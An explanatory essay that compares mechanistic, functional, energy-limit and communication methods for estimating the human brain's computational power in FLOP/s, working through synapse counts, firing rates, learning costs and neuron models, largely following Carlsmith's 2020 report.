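# Estimating the computational power of the human brain: four methods compared

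## What is being estimated, and the brain facts and units it takes

Researchers who estimate the computational power of the human brain want to know how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need in order to do what a brain does. The mathematician John von Neumann made an early attempt in 1958. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later used such estimates to forecast when machines would match human abilities.

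No instrument measures the brain's computational power, so every figure is calculated from inputs that someone chose. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists published estimates from 1e12 to 1e28 operations per second (1e12 is a one followed by twelve zeros). *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the fullest treatment of the question. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and settled on a central figure of about 1e15.

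Newer estimates still disagree. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the range in the literature at 1e15 to 1e17 and takes the middle. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6e16 to 1.72e18 from one calculation and 6.24e18 from another. The first calculation multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per neuron per cycle and by 1,000 to 2,000 cycles per second, the fastest rate that a neuron's recovery time allows. Real neurons fire closer to once a second on average, and changing only that input lowers the result roughly a thousandfold, to around 1e14 or 1e15. Some of the remaining disagreement arises because people who appear to be estimating the same thing are often estimating different things.

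### Floating point operations and precision

A computer stores a floating point number as a set of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is a floating point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. For scale, the V100, a data-centre chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer performs about 4e17.

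Brains do not do floating point arithmetic, so a brain estimate in FLOP/s gives the amount of arithmetic a computer would do per second in place of the brain's electrical and chemical events. Carlsmith points out that this assumes only that enough arithmetic could do the same tasks, not that the brain resembles a computer.

FLOPs also differ in precision, the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Scientific computing generally uses 64 bits and the standard format is 32, while AI chips now run at 16, 8 or even 4. Sharma estimates that each halving of precision allows two to four times as many operations per joule, so going from 64 bits to 8, which is three halvings, allows 8 to 64 times as many operations for the same energy. Yet many brain estimates never state a precision. The 2025 neuromorphic estimate counts 64-bit operations, whereas Carlsmith has 8-bit operations in mind,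 so the hardware needed for the two estimates differs by more than their FLOP counts do.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are the cells that carry most of the brain's fast signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals from other neurons, and one long projection, the axon, that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms (ions) different inside and outside the cell, and this difference produces a voltage across the membrane.

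When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage jumps briefly in a pulse called a spike. The spike travels down the axon to its many endings, each of which sits close to another cell at a junction called a synapse. There the spike lets calcium into the ending, and the calcium can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. They cross the gap and bind to receptors on the receiving neuron, which opens channels that slightly raise or lower its voltage. If enough of these small increases add up, that neuron fires a spike too.

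Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and most estimates of brain computation count these events. A spike affects the receiving neuron more strongly at some synapses than at others, and modellers usually summarise this strength in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, which is called synaptic plasticity. It is one of the main ways the brain learns, though neurons also change their general excitability and grow or lose synapses.

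A computer probably doesn't need to record a synaptic weight very precisely. The Salk Institute (2024) reported that researchers studying rat brain tissue could distinguish 24 categories of synaptic strength, which means each synapse holds between 4.1 and 4.6 bits of information. (Picking one of 24 equally likely options takes about 4.6 bits.) Earlier measurements that Carlsmith collected mostly fall at or below that level, and noise seems to limit a neuron's voltage to 6 or 7 bits at most. He therefore guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

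The brain has other signals too. Some chemicals diffuse widely and adjust whole groups of neurons, some cells pass current directly to each other through pores, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may do more than maintenance. Anyone who counts only spikes through synapses assumes that these other processes add little to the total.

### How many neurons and synapses there are

The standard estimate for the number of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion. It comes from a 2009 study by Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group and replaced a round figure of 100 billion that had circulated for years without a clear source. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, went back to the data and found that the estimate rests on the brains of four men, with counts of roughly 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. Their mean is 86.1 billion and their standard deviation is 8.1 billion. With only four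 brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average is 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4 billion, or about 73 to 99 billion.

Goriely could find only one other whole-brain study using the technique, from Roberto Lent's group. It covered five women aged 71 to 84 and gave a mean of 67.3 billion neurons, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The two studies' intervals meet only at their edges. Age, sex, brain weight or laboratory procedure could account for the difference, but nobody has a good explanation. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, nonetheless defended the 86 billion figure against criticism of its sample size, while recommending caution in its use. It is still the commonly quoted figure, and Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) repeats it, along with "roughly 100 trillion synapses".

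The dispute over the neuron count hardly matters for an estimate of FLOP/s, because 61 and 99 billion differ by a factor of 1.6, while other inputs are uncertain by factors of ten. The location of the neurons matters more, at least for methods that scale up from one region. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, holds about 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons, or 19%, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

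Synapse counts are much less certain. The usual range is 1e14 to 1e15, which follows from a textbook figure of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and about 1e11 neurons. Such numbers are sometimes poorly sourced. For example, AI Impacts quotes a Wikipedia passage that gives 1e15 synapses for a three-year-old and 1e14 to 5e14 for an adult. The passage cites a 2005 journal article, most of which AI Impacts had not accessed. It also gives an average of 7,000 synapses on each of 1e11 neurons, which implies a total of 7e14, above its own adult range.

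Electron microscopy offers a rough check. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* (2025) reports an average of 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in part of the human entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory, compared with 0.49 in another cortical area. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives the brain's volume as about 1,350 cubic centimetres, or 1.35e15 cubic micrometres. If the whole brain had those densities, it would hold 5.5e14 to 6.6e14 synapses. That is probably too many, since much of the brain is white matter, bundles of axons with few synapses. Two patches of cortex can't settle a whole-brain count, and the cerebellum is built differently, but the calculation makes the top of the usual range look high. Neither the density data nor the neuron dispute gives a reason to abandon 1e14 to 1e15 as a working range.

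The brain consumes 15 to 25 watts, according to the same source, and most authors use 20. A V100 draws 300 watts.

### Enough, the least possible, and "equivalent"

Estimating how much computation it takes to do what a brain does requires first defining what a brain does. Carlsmith defines it as performing tasks, which means taking in certain inputs and producing suitable outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and taking at most a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*. His definition leaves aside whether a machine that did these things would be conscious or would count as a copy of a particular person.

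Three questions about the brain's computational power are easy to confuse, and Carlsmith separates them by comparing the brain to a bridge. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only bridge you can study is an old one. If it is made of 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 is enough. In the same way, a study of the brain might show that some number of FLOP/s, called a sufficient budget, is enough to match it, given the right software.

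The minimum computation needed for the brain's tasks could be lower than the amount the brain uses. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows that the minimum is no more than 100,000, but a better engineer might need far fewer. Finding the true minimum for the brain's tasks would require working out the best possible algorithms for them, which counting synapses can't reveal. The gap might be small for some tasks. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the project, expected the brain to perform at least a few tasks in close to the most efficient way possible, using most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim. If Christiano is right, estimates based on the brain are more informative about the minimum than the bridge comparison suggests.

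Popular accounts most often refer to the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain. Suppose the old bridge is steel. We can't say how many bricks it is equivalent to until we know what the bricks have to achieve. If they only have to get people across the river, we are again asking for the minimum number needed. If they also have to reproduce the old bridge's structure, the answer depends on how closely.

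The computing power needed to model a brain depends greatly on how closely the model must resemble it. In their 2008 study of whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a model of neuron populations would need 1e15 FLOP/s, a network of individual spiking neurons 1e18, and a model that follows the random behaviour of single molecules 1e43. Researchers who have since taken up that programme still leave the level of detail open. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which need only match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs "at a chosen level of biophysical detail".

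Carlsmith doubts that the brain has one natural level at which its real algorithm runs. His best argument uses a machine that people fully understand, an old microprocessor called the MOS 6502, running the video game Donkey Kong. An imitation could copy the chip's transistors, its logic gates, or the circuits that add numbers, or it could simply play the game the same way. Each is a correct account of how the chip does its job, and each takes a different number of FLOP/s. The most detailed account isn't the most accurate measure of capacity. Simulating a V100 chip transistor by transistor would take many more FLOP/s than the 1e14 that the chip itself performs, so simulating a brain in fine detail could likewise overstate its capacity.

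One could instead estimate the FLOP/s of the first human-built system that matches the brain's performance. This figure bears most directly on AI forecasts, but estimating it requires already knowing a good deal about which systems people will manage to build. Another option is to estimate the FLOP/s needed to do any task that the brain could in principle be programmed to do. This works for a V100, since no programmer can get more than 1e14 FLOP/s out of it by the intended means, but it is unclear where programming a brain stops and rebuilding it begins.

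The brain can still serve as a rough unit. Sharma expresses the computing capacity of whole civilisations in "brain-equivalents" of 1e16 FLOP/s, and says explicitly that the unit is a yardstick, not a claim that this much hardware would reproduce a mind. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, considers counting basic operations to gauge how many AI minds there might be. This avoids having to decide where one digital individual ends and the next begins, but Shiller notes that it requires some idea of what the operation counts mean.

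### What the number leaves out

FLOP/s measures only arithmetic speed. A computer also needs memory to hold its data and bandwidth to move the data to its arithmetic units, which otherwise sit idle. As an idealisation, Carlsmith assumes that everything other than FLOP/s is available in adequate but not absurdly abundant amounts. The upper limit matters because, with unlimited memory, a giant table of stored answers could replace most of the arithmetic.

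In practice, these other resources often run out first. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a very large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the model's anatomy at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips, ahead of raw processing, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. They estimate that simulating a simplified mouse brain takes about 1e14 FLOP/s, which a single modern AI chip can supply. But the simulation also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and such a chip holds 288 gigabytes.

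The number also leaves out the software. A computer powerful enough to do what the brain does would still need the right program, and finding that program may be the hard part. In machine learning, training produces the program and takes far more computation than running the finished system once.

### Four methods

The mechanistic method starts from the brain's signalling. An estimator counts the events that seem to matter, mainly spikes through synapses, assigns each a number of FLOPs, and adds more for the processes that make neurons fire, for learning and for other signals. The total is enough computation to perform the brain's tasks if a model with that much detail would perform them, and nearly all the disagreement is about whether it would.

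The functional method ignores the brain's mechanisms and starts with a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, such as the retina or some portion of the visual cortex. It takes the FLOP/s the machine uses and divides by the part's share of the whole brain. The result can also be a sufficient budget, provided that the machine does everything the brain part does and that the rest of the brain needs no more FLOP/s for its size than that part, but both conditions are doubtful.

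The energy-limit method gives an upper bound on the brain's computation. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy needed to erase a bit of information, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase only so many bits per second. Converting this limit into a bound on the FLOP/s a computer would need also requires assuming that one FLOP can replace the useful brain operation that uses the least energy.

In the communication method, researchers estimate how much information travels between the brain's parts. They then look at how communication relates to FLOP/s in computers, and infer what the brain's FLOP/s would be if the relationship were similar. However, evolution may have balanced communication and computation differently than chip designers have. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly, mostly in the hope that others will develop it.

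## Counting operations at the synapses

Most applications of the mechanistic method multiply three numbers: how many synapses the brain has, how many spikes reach an average synapse each second, and how many FLOPs a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse. The product of the first two is the number of spikes through synapses per second. A spike travels to every ending of the axon, so the average firing rate of neurons can serve as the second number, provided that neurons with many outgoing synapses don't fire unusually often or rarely.

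Carlsmith multiplies the usual estimate of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses by an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each, so the total ranges from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Middle values of 3e14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOPs per spike give 9e14 FLOP/s, close to his central figure of 1e15.

### How often neurons fire

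Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second in bursts, but the average over all neurons is far lower. The best evidence for this lower average comes from the brain's energy supply.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated how many spikes the human cortex's energy supply can sustain. Brain scans show that a gram of cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose a minute. Each glucose molecule yields about 30 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, so 475 grams of cortex can use 3.4e21 ATP molecules a minute. About half of this drives the pumps that move ions across cell membranes. Most of the pumping, 1.3e21 molecules a minute, maintains the resting voltages of neurons and glia, which leaves 3.9e20 a minute for restoring the ions that spikes displace. Restoring the ions displaced by a single spike, and by the voltage changes it causes at thousands of synapses, takes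 2.2e9 ATP molecules. Dividing 3.9e20 by 2.2e9, by 60 seconds and by 1.9e10 cortical neurons gives 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or one spike every six seconds.

The figure for the energy used by a human spike is itself extrapolated from rodents, for which Attwell and Laughlin calculated it in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). Lennie assumed that a human neuron has 17,500 synapses and that its axons and dendrites are 2.5 times as long as a rat's, and so estimated that each spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's.

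He then varied the inputs to his estimate. If synapses fail to pass on a spike 20% of the time instead of 50%, the firing rate that the brain's energy supply can sustain falls to 0.12, and if they fail 80% of the time, it rises to 0.24. Using the highest glucose measurement in the literature gives 0.51. When he changed five inputs together to raise the rate, he got 0.94.

Lennie concludes that no single input has a large effect on the estimate, but his supplement contains an exception, the pumps' share of the cortex's energy use. Published values run from 40% to 60%. At 60% the sustainable rate is 0.30 spikes per second, and at 40% it is only 0.02. Spikes can use only the energy left over after maintaining the resting voltages, so a modest change in the total makes a large change in the remainder. The figure of 0.16 could therefore easily be several times too high or too low. The argument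 is much stronger as evidence for an upper limit than for an exact rate. At 1.8 spikes per second the cortex would push energy use above what the whole brain normally consumes, and at 13 above what the whole body does. AI Impacts went through the same calculation and thought an average much above one spike per second was unlikely.

Recordings from living animals give higher numbers, mostly between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. The neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted tended to assume 1 to 10. But experimenters usually find neurons by detecting their spikes, so cells that rarely fire are often missed. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. If the recorded cells average 5 spikes per second and nine in ten neurons in the area are silent, the true average is 0.5.

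Estimates of the firing rate in the visual cortex depend heavily on these silent cells. The region's glucose use rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering scene. Lennie calculates that if its neurons are silent in the dark, the extra glucose would support an average of 0.8 spikes per second per neuron. If they already average 3 per second in the dark, as 230 neurons recorded in lightly anaesthetised macaques did, the total in bright light would be about 5. He considers the lower figure more probable because spontaneously active cells are easier to find.

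Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy argument and settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. A true average of 10 would raise the top of his range by a factor of ten. The energy calculation covers only the neocortex, which has about a fifth of the brain's neurons, so applying it to the whole brain is an assumption. The firing rate and the synapse count are also not independent. About 60% of the energy used by a spike is spent at synapses, so a brain with more synapses can sustain fewer spikes on the same energy. Lennie's inputs imply 3.3e14 synapses in the cortex and, at 0.16 spikes per second, about 5e13 spikes through synapses per second. Even at 0.94 spikes per second, the figure is only 3e14. It seems hard for the brain to supply enough energy for the combination at the top of the range, 1e15 synapses each receiving a spike every second.

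### What one spike does at a synapse

The lowest estimate is one FLOP, which adds the synaptic weight to a running total representing the receiving neuron's voltage. The AI researcher Dario Amodei, who advised on the project, suggested this model to Carlsmith.

Some researchers count two FLOPs for each spike that reaches a synapse, because artificial neural networks multiply each input by a weight before adding it. The multiplication is needed when the input is a graded number, such as a firing rate. But a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the weight can be added without multiplying. Conveying a firing rate also takes several spikes, so two FLOPs per rate would probably come to fewer than two per spike.

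To judge how exact the addition has to be, it helps to know how precisely the brain sets synaptic strengths. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) studied this in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, by comparing pairs of synapses formed by one axon on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have received the same spikes and sat on the same receiving cell, so they should be equally strong if the brain sets synaptic strengths exactly. The researchers used the size of the spine, the small bump on the dendrite where the synapse sits, as a measure of strength. In 17 such pairs, the two spines were nearly the same size, with a typical variation of about 8%, although spines in the tissue as a whole differed in volume by a factor of 60. About 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits, fit into that range.

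This precision is surprising, because individual synapses are unreliable. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that releases transmitter on one spike in ten would have to average across 1,306 spikes to hold its size within 8%. That would take 22 minutes at one spike per second, and more than two hours at Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second.

Later measurements have not raised the figure. The 24 categories of synaptic strength that the Salk Institute reported in 2024 come from *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, by Samavat, Bartol and colleagues. A broader comparison across mammals, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, estimates 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or 4 to 10 distinguishable states, and attributes the difference to its method of estimating information. *Attractor neural networks with double well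 synapses* cites a few experiments in which synapses switched between two states, which would be one bit. All of these values fit well within the 8-bit arithmetic that Carlsmith assumes.

A single addition leaves out the randomness of transmitter release. The probability that a spike triggers release at a given site ranges from below 0.1 to above 0.9. Most network models leave this randomness out too. A program can imitate it by drawing a random number for each spike, which Paul Christiano expected to take little computation. But the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that it is an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in some computationally complex way.

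It also leaves out time, because the effect of a spike on the receiving neuron rises and fades over some milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who studies computation in biology and electronics, treated this response as central to what a synapse does. In a 2010 book he counted 40 FLOPs for computing its shape over 20 milliseconds, or two FLOPs per millisecond only while the response lasts. He added one FLOP for the synaptic weight and at least ten for learning, for a total of about 50 per spike.

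The shape of a synapse's response can matter, because two inputs that overlap in time may make a neuron fire when the same inputs further apart would not. But a program might reproduce the overlap without following each synapse separately. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted, Anthony Zador and Adam Marblestone, thought modellers could summarise these responses fairly easily or leave them out. Shaul Druckmann pointed to the NMDA receptor, whose effects last longer and make the neuron's behaviour more complicated.

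Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for other possible omissions. Nobody has derived 100 from a model of the synapse, and it is best read as the single addition multiplied by 100 as a safety margin.

### Why the older totals were higher

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 1e16 synapse operations per second, which he compared with a separate estimate based on the brain's power supply. The chip designer Carver Mead published a version of the same method in 1990, as did Kurzweil in 1999 and the physicist Max Tegmark in 2017. In 2005 Kurzweil added a higher estimate that assumes 1,000 calculations per spike to account for interactions within dendrites.

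The best-known version is probably in Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which multiplies 1e11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5e17, which Bostrom gave as 1e17 operations per second. Changing only the firing rate, from 100 to 1 per second, lowers the product to 2.5e15. The 5 bits measure information rather than arithmetic, and replacing them with a single addition lowers the total to 5e14, inside Carlsmith's range for one FLOP per spike. The firing rate accounts for most of the difference between Bostrom's and Carlsmith's estimates. By Lennie's estimate, a cortex that averaged 100 spikes per second would use 79 times its normal energy.

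The last column below applies the same change to the other estimates. The estimates use different units (bits, "calculations", "operations"), so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Author | Year | Synapses | Spikes per second | Charge per spike | Published total | Total at 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 1989 | 1e15 | 10 | 1 | 1e16 | 1e15 |
| Mead | 1990 | 1e16 | 10 | 1 | 1e16 | 1e16 |
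| Bostrom | 1998 | 5e14 | 100 | 5 | 1e17 | 2.5e15 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 1e14 | 200 | 1 | 2e16 | 1e14 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 1e14 | 200 | 1,000 | 1e19 | 1e17 |
| Sarpeshkar | 2010 | 2.4e14 | 5 | 50 | 6e16 | 1.2e16 |
| Tegmark | 2017 | 1e15 | 1 | 1 | 1e15 | 1e15 |

Mead's inputs multiply to 1e17, not the total he published. When all seven estimates use the same firing rate, five lie between 1e14 and 1e16, and the other two are higher because they count more operations per spike. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. As Carlsmith points out, they share one approach, so an error in that approach would make them all wrong.

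Bostrom said that the true value could not be much higher than 1e17 but might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often fire together to carry one signal above the noise. In a note to his paper, he also interprets the factor of 100 as the number of steps per second in a simulation with 10-millisecond steps. Kurzweil's 200 similarly comes from the five milliseconds a connection needs to reset. On this reading, each number is how many times per second a program processes every synapse, whether or not a spike has arrived, and need not be an average firing rate.

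### Paying for spikes or paying for time

Whether to count operations at every time step or only when a spike arrives affects the estimate more than any other choice in the calculation. If a program updates each of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses once a millisecond, a common time step in brain simulations, it makes 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second. Even at one FLOP per update, the low end of this estimate equals the high end of Carlsmith's range. Counting only spikes lowers the estimate by a factor of 1,000 if each synapse receives one spike per second, and by a factor of 10,000 if it receives one every ten seconds.

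Several prominent estimates are based on operations per time step. In their study of brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of components by the number of steps per second, as did the neuroscientist Henry Markram in a public talk. Other modellers count operations per spike. In a large cortical simulation at IBM, which Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described in 2009, the program updated every neuron at each step but a synapse only when a spike arrived.

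Whether a program can skip the milliseconds between spikes depends on what happens at the synapse during them. If the weight stays constant, there is nothing to compute. If some quantity fades at a known rate, the program can wait for the next spike and calculate the total decay in one step. But if the synapse's state keeps responding to something that changes unpredictably, such as the receiving neuron's voltage, the program has to follow both as they change.

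Computers do not always exploit the saving. Much of the work ordinary AI chips do is multiplying by zero, and some chip designers are trying to avoid this waste. Carlsmith regards it as an engineering problem with no bearing on how much computation the brain's tasks need. That seems right for a weight that does not change between spikes, but it is less clear for the more complex synapses that some theories of learning require.

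Finer time steps would raise the count further. Neurons in an owl's auditory system respond to differences of less than 10 microseconds between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. If every synapse in a human brain needed steps of 10 microseconds, the count would be at least 1e19 to 1e20. There is no good reason to think they all do. Such precision may be confined to a few circuits, and the owl's neurons may achieve it by combining many less precise inputs.

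### What learning adds

The count so far assumes that synaptic weights are constant. Learning changes them for periods ranging from a fraction of a second to years, and a sufficient compute budget has to cover learning too.

The slowest synaptic changes add almost nothing to the computation required. Adult mice lose and regrow 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines in two weeks. At the upper rate, a brain with 1e14 synapses would replace about 4 million per second, while at least 1e13 spikes pass through synapses each second. A program could use a million FLOPs for each replacement and still need less than half of the lowest estimate for synaptic computation. De Schutter noted that networks can also rewire themselves within tens of minutes, which would increase this very small requirement.

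Changes in synaptic weight are more frequent, and the computation they require depends on the learning rule. In 1998 Bostrom guessed that the brain might use only two or three learning rules and that scientists were not far from knowing them. More than two decades later Carlsmith found no consensus among neuroscientists about which rules the brain uses, so he asked experts how much computation various candidates would require.

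The oldest candidate learning rules are Hebbian, under which a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the two neurons it connects and, in some versions, a reward signal. Each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs. Chris Eliasmith uses a Hebbian rule in his large brain simulations, and Zador expected the general outline of these rules to be correct.

A second candidate, gradient descent, comes from machine learning. It works out how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. This calculation runs backwards through the network and takes about as much computation as running it forwards, so a network that learns this way needs roughly twice the computation of a static one. Researchers have long disputed whether neurons could do anything similar, but three of the neuroscientists Carlsmith spoke to, Konrad Kording,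 Barak Pearlmutter and Blake Richards, favoured estimates in this range. More elaborate methods also take account of how the error curves, and the computation they need grows much faster than the network does. Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses one. Methods that try random changes and keep those that bring a reward need less computation than gradient descent, but Richards thought they would need more experience than people get.

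The third candidate addresses a problem with memory. New experiences overwrite old memories if synapses change easily, but synapses that are hard to change learn too little. In a model that Benna and Fusi published in 2016, each synapse has several interacting variables that change at different speeds, which may let it learn new things while keeping old memories. Carlsmith estimates that such a synapse needs 2 to 30 times as many operations as one with a single variable, but calls this very uncertain. When Kaplanis and colleagues gave such synapses to artificial learning agents in 2018, the agents forgot less of what they had learned. The program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run, even with 30 variables added to each synapse.

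He allows up to 100 FLOPs for learning each time a spike passes through a synapse, the same upper limit as for transmission. His low estimate is below 1, in case synaptic changes are rare enough to ignore. Because he rounds to the nearest factor of ten, adding learning leaves his range at 1e13 to 1e17.

Carlsmith also tries to estimate how much computation learning requires from its energy use, assuming that processes which do more computation use more energy. This argument is loose, because a process can use little energy and still take many FLOPs to simulate. He attributes more than half of the cortex's energy to ordinary signalling, and infers that learning would less than double the total computation. But Lennie's breakdown gives only 41%, with 28% for neurons' resting voltages and 13% for spiking. Carlsmith appears to have counted the 13% twice. With the correct figure, learning could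 raise the total to at most 2.4 times the computation for signalling, even if it used all the remaining energy, much of which goes to maintaining the cells.

The larger risk is that "twice the cost" doubles the wrong baseline. Doubling one FLOP per spike adds little compute, but Kording suggested that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which greatly outnumber its synapses. If so, an estimate that counts only synapses would miss most of the learning. The estimate also depends on the time step. If 30 variables at each synapse had to change every millisecond, updating them would take 3e18 to 3e19 FLOP/s. The slow variables in Benna and Fusi's model presumably don't need such frequent updates, but nobody has shown how rarely a program could update them and still learn as well as a brain does.

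### Neuromodulators, glia and electrical synapses

Some of the brain's other signals clearly affect behaviour, but Carlsmith adds nothing to his estimate for them. An essential signal can still take little computation, and he argues that most of these signals are slower than spikes, less precisely targeted, or less common.

The argument works best for neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons. Many drift through the fluid between cells, sometimes for minutes, and act on receptors that respond slowly. Neurons also release them rarely. At some nerve endings, it takes around 400 spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a common type of modulator. Cells that produce oxytocin release about one packet every few seconds. If all 86 billion neurons released packets at that rate, there would be a few times 1e10 releases per second, hundreds of times fewer than the lowest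 count of spikes through synapses. Bostrom similarly wrote in 1998 that the balance of these chemicals is crucial to the brain but contains very little information compared with its synapses.

Glia are harder to dismiss. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes track whether the animal's efforts are failing and eventually make it give up. Astrocytes can respond to nearby neurons in just over a tenth of a second and can detect activity at a single synapse, so they are not always slow or imprecise. The argument for allotting glia little computation therefore relies on their number and energy use. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, and only 20% to 40% of glia are astrocytes. If modeling a glial cell takes as much computation as modeling a neuron, including all glia would about double the total, which Kording considered negligible beside the other uncertainties. One estimate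 also puts a non-neuronal cell's energy use at about 3% of a neuron's.

Counting astrocytes as single cells understates their computation if the right unit is the contact between an astrocyte and a synapse. An astrocyte may have more connections than a neuron, and some researchers estimate that it influences two million synapses. That figure can't be typical of the whole brain, because many astrocytes would have to share each synapse. The brain has roughly 85 billion glia, so even if only 20% are astrocytes, there are 1.7e10 of them. At two million synapses each, the total would be 3.4e16, over thirty times the highest usual synapse count.

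The argument is weakest for electrical synapses, the pores through which current passes directly between cells. They are faster than chemical synapses and just as precisely targeted, so only their rarity can keep their total computation small. Eliasmith said a modeller can treat one as a connection that updates at every time step. With steps of a millisecond, that is 1,000 updates per second, compared with at most about one spike per second at a chemical synapse. Electrical synapses would then have to be at least 1,000 times rarer than chemical ones to need less computation in total, and Carlsmith has no count that shows they are. He relies on the impression that neuroscientists regard them as minor. Pearlmutter expected them to be easy to model because their effect is nearly proportional to the voltage difference between the cells. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating a worm's nervous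 system, thought they could produce complicated dynamics that take a lot of computation to model.

Some experts also doubted the general argument. Eve Marder, who studies small neural circuits, said that the familiar division between fast and slow processes comes partly from the limits of experiments and computers, and that the two constantly interact in a living nervous system. Marblestone thought it hard to rule out that slow chemical signals are numerous and varied enough to do a great deal of computation together. The slowness of these processes would not reduce the computation a simulation needs if it had to update them all as often as the fastest ones.

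Carlsmith accepts that he can't rule this out. He bases his guess mainly on the fact that computational neuroscientists treat spikes and changing synapses as the main way the brain computes, and he concedes that they may do so partly because spikes are what their instruments can record. He also thinks the people he interviewed probably leaned towards lower estimates than the field as a whole.

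## Deciding how detailed a model of each neuron must be

A model has to add up the effects of spikes at synapses and then compute whether the receiving neuron fires, a step Carlsmith calls a firing decision. Since the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for every neuron, firing decisions might seem to add almost nothing to the total computation. Barak Pearlmutter expected them to be "in the noise" compared with the synapses.

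But the synapse count includes only the work done when spikes arrive, and a program must also keep checking whether each neuron should spike. If it checks once a millisecond, it makes 1,000 checks per neuron per second, while each synapse receives only 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. The totals are still roughly similar because there are far more synapses than neurons. With 1e11 neurons, the round number Carlsmith uses, the program makes 1e14 checks per second, compared with 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses. The total computation then depends on how much arithmetic each check takes, which differs by a factor of millions between neuroscientists' models.

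### Neurons without branches

The simplest models ignore a neuron's shape and treat it as a single point. The point neuron that needs the least computation is the unit used in most artificial neural networks. It adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The FLOP count for synapses already includes the additions, so comparing the total with zero adds only about one FLOP. The output represents a firing rate rather than a single spike, so a program can update it less often. Updating 1e11 neurons every 10 milliseconds takes 1e11 × 100 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s.

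Integrate-and-fire models produce spikes. The voltage v rises with the input current I and leaks back towards its resting level. When v crosses a threshold, the program records a spike and resets v. Each millisecond, the program replaces v with v + I + a − bv, where a and b are constants. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counted four operations for this update and one for the threshold check. Five operations per neuron per millisecond come to 5e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

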